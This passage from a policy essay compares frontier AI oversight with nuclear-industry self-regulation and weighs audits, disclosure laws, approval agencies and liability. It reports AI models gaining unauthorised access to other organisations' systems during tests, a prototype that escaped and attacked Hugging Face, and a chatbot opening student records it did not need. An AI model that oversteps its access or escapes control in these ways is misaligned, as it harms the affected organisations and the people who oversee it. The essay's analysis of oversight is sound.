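Pate also objected that the company was adding too many monitors outside the chain of command, which could make managers feel less responsible. That is a reasonable worry about any company that responds to a scandal by creating committees. But the General Electric engineers were also outside the chain of command, and without them the NRC might not have learned that operators were asleep.

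### Davis-Besse puts off an inspection

In 2001, after another plant found cracked tubes in the lid of its reactor, the NRC asked similar plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year or explain why it was safe to wait. Davis-Besse would have had to shut down for the inspection. Its owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refuelling stop at the end of March. It told the NRC that closing early could be expensive and cause power shortages, according to CBS News' *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run* (2002). The NRC and FirstEnergy compromised on mid-February.

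In March, FirstEnergy found that leaking acid had eaten a pineapple-sized hole through the reactor's six-inch-thick steel lid. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, only a lining less than a third of an inch thick was holding back the cooling water, and it had bulged and begun to crack. The delay let the reactor run for about six more weeks in that condition, though it didn't cause the hole, which had probably been growing for several years. FirstEnergy later acknowledged that its managers had focused on production and done the minimum that regulations required.

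The NRC missed the problem partly because it considered FirstEnergy a good performer and so inspected the plant less. Its inspector general said staff had allowed the delay largely out of concern for the company's finances, a finding the NRC's chairman sharply criticised, according to the trade magazine ENR. The wider industry had also failed to follow up relevant experience from other plants, according to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary of the official review. Spreading such experience was one of INPO's main jobs. Because INPO's scores are secret, outsiders can't easily tell whether it missed the danger at Davis-Besse or warned the company and was ignored.

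The NRC may again be relying too heavily on a good record. Camacho reports that the agency plans to reduce inspections and that Nieh has justified this by citing the industry's strong safety culture.

### Would it work between competitors?

| Condition | Nuclear power after 1979 | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Few operators | A few dozen power companies | Fewer companies, but some are in China, and anyone can run a model whose weights are public |
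| No competition for customers | Most sold power in their own areas at regulated prices | Strong competition, with customers who can leave quickly |
| Shared insurance | A jointly owned insurer and shared liability | No comparable scheme |
| Common technology | Two main types of reactor | Similar methods, but secret details |
| A regulator able to close plants | The NRC, with published rules | The US government has restricted models, but without settled safety standards |

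AI companies most closely resemble nuclear operators in sharing a common technology. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, so a lesson from one company would probably be useful to the others.

Competition is the biggest difference. In the first hypothetical release decision, a company gained $150 million by skipping three months of tests. Suppose it has four rivals, and an accident would lead governments to impose restrictions that cost each rival $10 billion. A 1% risk of an accident then costs each rival $100 million on average, or $400 million in total. The rivals have good reason to make the company wait, and a penalty of more than $150 million could do it.

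But if delaying the model would also move $400 million of sales to rivals, the rivals would benefit from the delay even if the model were safe. In 1979, a power company in Michigan had little to gain from keeping a Pennsylvania plant closed, so its engineers could inspect the plant fairly. AI companies that judged one another's models might be too harsh or agree to be lenient with each other. An industry body could avoid some of this by employing permanent inspectors instead of borrowing rivals' staff.

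Competition does not always stop companies from sharing safety information. American power companies now compete in some areas but still share their experience through INPO. However, electricity is the same whoever generates it, while a detailed safety report on an AI model could help a rival build a better one. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence for that reason.

It is also unclear how far AI companies are hostages of each other. After the attack on Hugging Face, California sued only OpenAI, and Anthropic completed its stock market listing four months later. An accident might send customers to a rival. A catastrophe would probably hurt the whole industry, but companies may not act on that risk until one has happened.

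Rivalry with China need not rule out peer review. The World Association of Nuclear Operators organises inspections across borders, and two Chinese power companies belong to the regional centre that INPO runs for it. But INPO says that US export controls have reduced what it can share abroad, and controls on AI could be a bigger obstacle.

### What the AI industry has and what it might build

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing to INPO in AI. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum publishes technical guidance and supports safety research, and in 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This resembles INPO's exchange of fault reports, but the forum doesn't appear to inspect, score or penalise its members.

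*AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an October 2026 opinion article by Akhil Bhardwaj, proposes the nuclear industry as a blueprint. Bhardwaj considers government regulation essential but asks whether companies can act sooner, before they lose credibility and face legal consequences. He calls AI companies hostages of one another partly because, if one pushes ahead recklessly, others may feel they have to follow. Power companies had a different problem. Companies that fear a shared disaster have a reason to restrain a reckless rival, but the fear of falling behind gives them a reason to copy it, as in the racing model.

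Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a more official version in the summer of 2026. As Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes it, AI companies would fund a standards body under federal oversight. Reviews before release would be voluntary at first but could later become a condition of selling a model. Altman and Musk praised the plan, although Altman has proposed an international body. Amodei prefers a federal agency that can block releases.

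Axios compares Hassabis's proposal to FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision. FINRA may be a better model for AI than INPO because stockbrokers compete with one another, the law requires most of them to join, and FINRA's own staff examine them.

The voluntary stage is the weak point. Every American power company with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, but many start-ups designing reactors are reluctant to join. Of nine companies in a government programme for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that such companies are trying to make money and will question anything that doesn't directly help. An AI company in a hurry could do the same. Compulsory reviews would solve that problem, but critics fear that the largest companies would then shape rules that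 small ones can't afford to follow.

### When a joint pause could break the law

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. If OpenAI and Anthropic privately agreed to release nothing for three months, customers could sue for three times their losses, arguing that the agreement had deprived them of better or cheaper products.

A safety motive might not protect the companies. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had stopped its members from competing on price. The society said that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court rejected the argument that competition itself was harmful. AI companies that agreed to pause because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument. They could reply that their agreement was narrower and concerned specific tests, but no court seems to have ruled on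 such a case.

Companies can also use safety standards against a rival. In 1982 the Court held another engineering society liable after people on its boiler safety committee, one of whom worked for a leading manufacturer, used the society's name to suggest that a competitor's device was unsafe. An AI standards body would face the same danger if one company's employees could reject a competitor's model as unsafe.

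Companies face less legal risk when they share information about faults, or develop common tests and decide separately what to do with the results. They can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. A law would be a firmer basis for delay. If Congress required the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei has proposed, companies would be obeying the law rather than making a private agreement.

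### Whose losses would the industry count?

Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, objects to relying on the industry alone. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, he stresses the need to ensure that AI companies' decisions serve the public interest.

The nuclear record supports this objection. INPO has always worked alongside a regulator, and it made the most progress at Peach Bottom after the regulator had closed the plant. An industry body also only has reason to prevent harm that its members expect to pay for. In the invented example, the rivals wanted the company to wait because the 1% risk of an accident cost them $400 million on average. If they expected the public to blame only the company responsible, they would not have that reason to want a delay, but the average harm to society would still be $500 million.

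Secrecy makes this worse. INPO gave Peach Bottom its worst score more than a year before the NRC closed the plant, and the people living nearby had no right to know. Publishing every report might make staff less honest with inspectors. An AI standards body could instead keep its interviews private and send every failing score to a regulator automatically, whereas at Peach Bottom INPO had to ask the company to pass on its criticism.

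## Outside auditors, regulators and courts

A regulator that receives a failing score can respond only in ways the law allows. Governments have four main ways to check an AI company. They can make it disclose what it does, submit to an independent audit, get approval before releasing a model, or pay for the harm it causes. So far, American states and the European Union have relied mostly on disclosure, which interferes least with a company's decisions.

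### What companies must disclose

| Law | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; summarise risk assessments at release; report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect in January 2027 |
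| Illinois, SB 315 | Much the same, plus a yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect in January 2027; audits from January 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks; report serious incidents to regulators | 3% of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more | Regulators can impose fines since August 2026 |

The three states use the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI explains how a company can meet its duties under the AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to send regulators a safety framework and a report on each of their most powerful models, and normally to bring in outside evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still meet the act's duties. OpenAI (2026) says it was the first American company to sign,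 while Meta refused.

California's $1 million fine is trivial next to the $150 million that the company in the first invented release decision gained by skipping three months of tests. OpenAI takes in $1 million about every 20 minutes at its second-quarter rate. The EU's maximum fine is far larger, at about $800 million for a company of OpenAI's size. It would deter the invented company if the company thought it had more than a 19% chance of paying the full fine, or more than a 69% chance if a rival was ready to take its customers.

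The attack on Hugging Face exposed a gap in SB 53, which generally treats losing control of a model as a critical incident only if somebody dies or is injured. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had carried out the same intrusion, "we would likely call this a dangerous act of cyber-espionage".

In August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law, Fortune (2026) reports. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) says OpenAI wants companies to notify victims promptly when a model breaks into their systems during development or testing. The rule would be useful, but it wouldn't have warned Hugging Face, which discovered the attack before OpenAI did.

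### Did OpenAI break its own rules?

OpenAI says in its Frontier Governance Framework that it will assess each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and assign it a tier from one to three for each risk. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, California's AI safety law, at least three times. The group said OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

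OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and said the newer document describes how its practices fit legal requirements. But the Midas Project points out that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, but SB 53 requires a company to summarize its risk assessments when it releases a model, and OpenAI didn't say in its reply where readers can find a summary for loss of control.

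The Midas Project had made a similar complaint in February about GPT-5.3 Codex. OpenAI said at the time that its criteria were ambiguous. Fortune (2026) reports that Nathan Calvin of Encode, another advocacy group, had read the documents and disagreed.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini that companies choose their own rules and the law only makes them follow those rules. This gives companies a reason to promise less. OpenAI stands accused because it promised a tier for loss of control, and a company with a vaguer framework would have been harder to accuse. The Midas Project can't take its complaint to court under SB 53, because only the attorney general can enforce the law. Bonta's November suit over the Hugging Face attack relies on older laws instead.

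### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

An auditor can look for what a company leaves out. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed public example, although Anthropic took part voluntarily. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment, but Anthropic gave them free use of its models.

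METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, details of how Anthropic trains them and forecasts for a future model. It called this access "unprecedented" (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). But according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

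Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. Their main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. Other assumptions about the tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

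An outsider was useful here because people judge their own speed poorly. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work. That doesn't mean the company was making better models 12 times faster, since a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for computing power to run it.

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." One private indicator implied a factor of 1.97, so METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording wasn't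 false, since it matched Anthropic's best estimate, but readers also needed to know that the company might already have crossed its own threshold.

METR had sole control of its conclusions, but Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR could say where a redaction mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the redacted material includes METR's reasons for thinking that AI is the main cause of the current pace. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and had to rely on the redacted version.

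METR said the redactions left readers depending on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that they made the work harder to check, but said the redacted details could show other labs how to go faster. That danger is real, but a regulator with its own security-cleared experts could reduce it by checking the full version without publishing it.

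METR's assessment may have affected what Anthropic disclosed. In a securities filing that week, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Five days after METR published the assessment, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, though the timing doesn't prove METR was the reason.

### Is METR independent enough?

Amodei has compared evaluators like METR to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks many METR staff would have to step aside under the rules for financial auditors.

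METR's reviews and funding weaken the charge that it is too close to Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) wrote of Anthropic's February risk report, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It criticised the size and wording of a staff survey the report relied on. Anthropic responded by giving METR more access, and METR didn't soften its next review. METR could also do without Anthropic's goodwill, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

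But Gyges is right about authority, because Anthropic could end METR's access tomorrow, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Ending it would look bad, which gives METR some protection while the public is paying attention. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't own its shares or depend on it financially. It is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. This could give the public a second opinion, but it lets Anthropic favour whichever evaluator causes the least trouble.

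Other companies may be less open to outside auditors. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter to Altman citing reports that OpenAI restricted independent audits of its models' escapes. OpenAI has since given outside assessors access on terms it agreed with them.

### Who would hire a mandatory auditor?

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Cooley (2026) describes this as a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their processes work.

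The audits check whether a company complies with the law, which largely means following its own framework. An auditor would quickly have noticed any missing risk tiers at OpenAI, but couldn't have objected to a weak framework that the company had followed. The audits will also start late. If METR's estimate that task length doubles every 3.6 months holds, models in January 2028 will manage tasks about 15 times as long as models in November 2026 can.

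Illinois law lets each company choose and pay its own auditor, as Enron did. Latham & Watkins notes that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so outsiders who suspect an auditor was too lenient can't sue under it. Two California bills would regulate the auditors. AB 1405 would set rules for their registration and independence, and SB 813 would have the state designate organisations qualified to assess AI risks. Both had passed the legislature by early September, when Lehane announced OpenAI's support.

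Approving auditors keeps out the unqualified, but a company could still choose a lenient one from the approved list. The Gujarat experiment suggests that the state should assign auditors and pay them from a common fund. Illinois will charge large developers fees to cover the cost of running its law, and it could collect money for audits in the same way. The cost would be small. METR's work at Anthropic took about half a person-year, so a similar audit would cost around $1 million even if each expert cost $2 million a year. The harder problem would be finding enough qualified people.

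August (2026) argues in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* that audits must cover testing as well as released products. August, who audits AI systems, found that a university's chatbot had been opening students' personal records it didn't need. The engineers had fixed the fault when they saw the access logs, but they kept no record of it because no rule required one. August also wants companies to register frontier models before deployment and report incidents by a fixed legal deadline. None of these proposals would make a company slow down, so they are easier to pass, but they leave the release decision with the company.

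In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that mandatory audits may be premature because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and companies don't make claims precise enough for an auditor to confirm or refute. An official certificate could then give the public false confidence. This is another reason to start with factual checks, and to publish as much of the other evidence as possible so that independent researchers can debate it.

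### Approval before release

An auditor who finds a danger in a model can't keep it off the market. Amodei wants a federal agency modelled on the FAA that could block model releases from the agency's first day. Altman proposes a body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. According to Axios, it would be a US-led forum that certifies countries, companies and safety standards, and uses access to frontier models and markets to make countries and companies comply.

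Amodei's proposed agency could stop a model directly. Altman's proposed forum would depend on governments to shut out anyone it refused to certify, and a government might hesitate to do that to its own leading company. But the forum could reach companies that an American agency couldn't. The two ideas are compatible, and Hassabis's proposed industry-funded standards body could do the testing for either.

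OpenAI also supports mandatory national rules. Its June policy agenda would require the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate the most capable models, and would let a full federal law replace state laws on the same risks. But if Congress replaced the state laws with evaluations that had no consequences for failing, companies could end up with fewer obligations than they have now.

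There are several serious objections to an approval agency:

- **Capture.** An agency that depends on companies for information and experts may come to see things their way, as the FAA did with Boeing. Fortune also reports an expert's suspicion that OpenAI's support for stricter rules in California is partly an attempt to keep competitors out.
- **Entrenchment.** If a review costs a company $5 million, that is 1% of revenue for a company with sales of $500 million but about 0.02% for OpenAI. Lehane says the rules should apply only to the few laboratories at the frontier. That would protect most start-ups, though a small company that built a very dangerous model would need a review too, so the test should be what a model can do.
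- **Delay.** At the current rate of progress, the time horizon of the best models grows by about half in 60 days. The public would lose the benefits of the newer model for that time, while the company could keep using it internally.
- **Expertise.** The government would compete for staff with companies that pay leading researchers $5 million or more a year. It could hire outside evaluators for the technical work, but officials would still have to understand the results well enough to refuse a release.
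- **Competition with China.** An agency would treat American companies equally, so none would lose customers to another by waiting. Chinese companies could still catch up, and anyone can download a model whose weights are public.

How much an approval requirement would delay releases depends partly on how the law is written. A law could give the agency 60 days and then let the company release the model unless the agency had found a specific problem. That would put the burden of proof on the agency, as NASA's managers put it on Thiokol's engineers in 1986. Requiring the company to wait for approval is safer, but it would let an understaffed agency block good models by doing nothing. A reasonable compromise would be to approve small updates automatically and require the agency's approval for models that exceed a danger threshold.

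An agency would also need to review models used only internally, like the prototype that attacked Hugging Face. Lehane says OpenAI introduced a mandatory alignment evaluation for Astra before staff could use it more widely. The agency could require its own approval at that point, when the model is about to gain access to more systems.

Competition with China is a stronger argument against a long delay than a short one. If American companies lead by six months, a 60-day review would use up at most a third of that lead, and less if Chinese companies build partly on what the Americans release. Altman has called for government help coordinating a slowdown treaty with China. But a treaty would need a way to verify what each country was training, and companies that won't share their evidence with one another are unlikely to show it to a foreign government.

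### What the US administration wants

The Trump administration opposes a general licensing system but has intervened against particular models. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026) covers the federal suspension of Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June, which accompanied the order against Fable 5. The government then intervened over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Officials privately told Axios that a completely hands-off approach was untenable, but the administration publicly resisted anything like "an FDA for AI".

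By the autumn the administration was also seeking voluntary promises. Anthropic says it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In early November, Reuters reported that Trump didn't mind "guardrails" as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. As of early December, the administration therefore seems unlikely to support an agency like the one Amodei proposed.

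The government has shown that it can stop a model within days, which no body inside an AI company has done in public against its leaders' wishes. But without published standards, companies can't predict what will trigger an order, and outsiders can't tell whether an order was about safety. Anthropic has particular reason to worry because it is still in court with the Department of War. An approval agency would need protection from politicians as well as from companies, or it could become a way to punish companies that displease the president.

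### Making companies pay for harm

Liability gives the company, which knows the most about the model, a reason to be careful, and it doesn't require a regulator to understand the model before release. In the first invented release decision, a company that had to pay for all the harm would expect to lose $500 million by releasing now and $200 million by waiting, so it would wait.

Courts are less reliable than that. A hospital may never learn which model helped an attacker, and a company can argue that the attacker would have succeeded anyway. If victims won less than 40% of the time, the company would expect to pay less than $200 million and would release the model. When a rival was ready to take its customers, waiting cost the company $600 million, so it would release the model even if it were certain to pay for all the harm. To prevent that, courts would have to award more than 1.2 times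 the harm if victims always won, or 2.4 times if they won half their cases.

Courts would struggle more with the largest catastrophes, which could bankrupt the company or leave nobody to sue. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed awarding extra damages in smaller cases that could have been much worse. Suppose an escaped model does $20 million of damage, and similar escapes have a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $1 trillion. Weil's approach could add $1 billion to the award. But the court would have to estimate that probability, and opposing experts' estimates would probably differ by a factor of 100.

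Compulsory insurance would make the company pay for the risk before it released anything. An insurer that charged the average loss would ask for $500 million to cover an immediate release and very little to cover one after the tests, so the company would save money by waiting. The insurer could also demand access to test results, as the nuclear industry's insurer does with INPO's reports. However, it would be as uncertain as everyone else about accidents that have never happened. Anthropic has also warned that a catastrophe could exceed the capacity of the whole insurance industry, in which case the worst losses would go uncovered unless governments covered them.

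### A lawsuit to stop development

Some groups have sued to prevent harm before it happens. On 12 November 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

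The warnings make it hard for the companies to call the danger imaginary. But private groups that sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, unlike the attorney general, must normally show that they have lost money or property, which is difficult when the catastrophe hasn't happened. A judge would also have to decide which models were too advanced, without any standard from lawmakers, and an order would bind only the companies in the case.

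The suit therefore seems unlikely to halt development. If it survives the early stages, the nonprofits could still obtain internal documents that no disclosure law covers. The suit could also do some harm, since executives who see their warnings used against them in court may stop giving warnings.

### What outsiders can supply

| Option | Information | Power to stop | Own staff and money | Protection from removal by those checked | Duty to answer to someone else |
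|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure law | Partly: what companies report | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Auditor hired by the company | Partly: what the company shares | No | Partly: the client pays | No | Partly |
| Auditor assigned by the state | Yes, if the law guarantees access | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Approval agency | Yes, if it can inspect internal models | Yes | Yes, if Congress funds it | Yes, but politicians may interfere | Yes |
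| Courts | Yes, but usually after the harm | Partly: they can order a company to stop | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A company can give its own gatekeepers staff, information and even a veto, but it can't easily protect them from itself or make them accountable to the people an accident would hurt. Public bodies can provide both that protection and that accountability. An auditor the company hires doesn't reliably provide either, so the Illinois law adds less independence than its term for the auditor, "independent third party", suggests.

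Only the approval agency could meet all five conditions, but it would learn of a danger late unless somebody inside the company told it. Auditors assigned by the state could work alongside the company's staff and have a duty to alert the agency within hours. If OpenAI had had such an auditor on 27 June, its incident responders would not have decided alone whether to let a suspicious evaluation continue. The auditor would still have had to recognise a danger that OpenAI's experts had misjudged.
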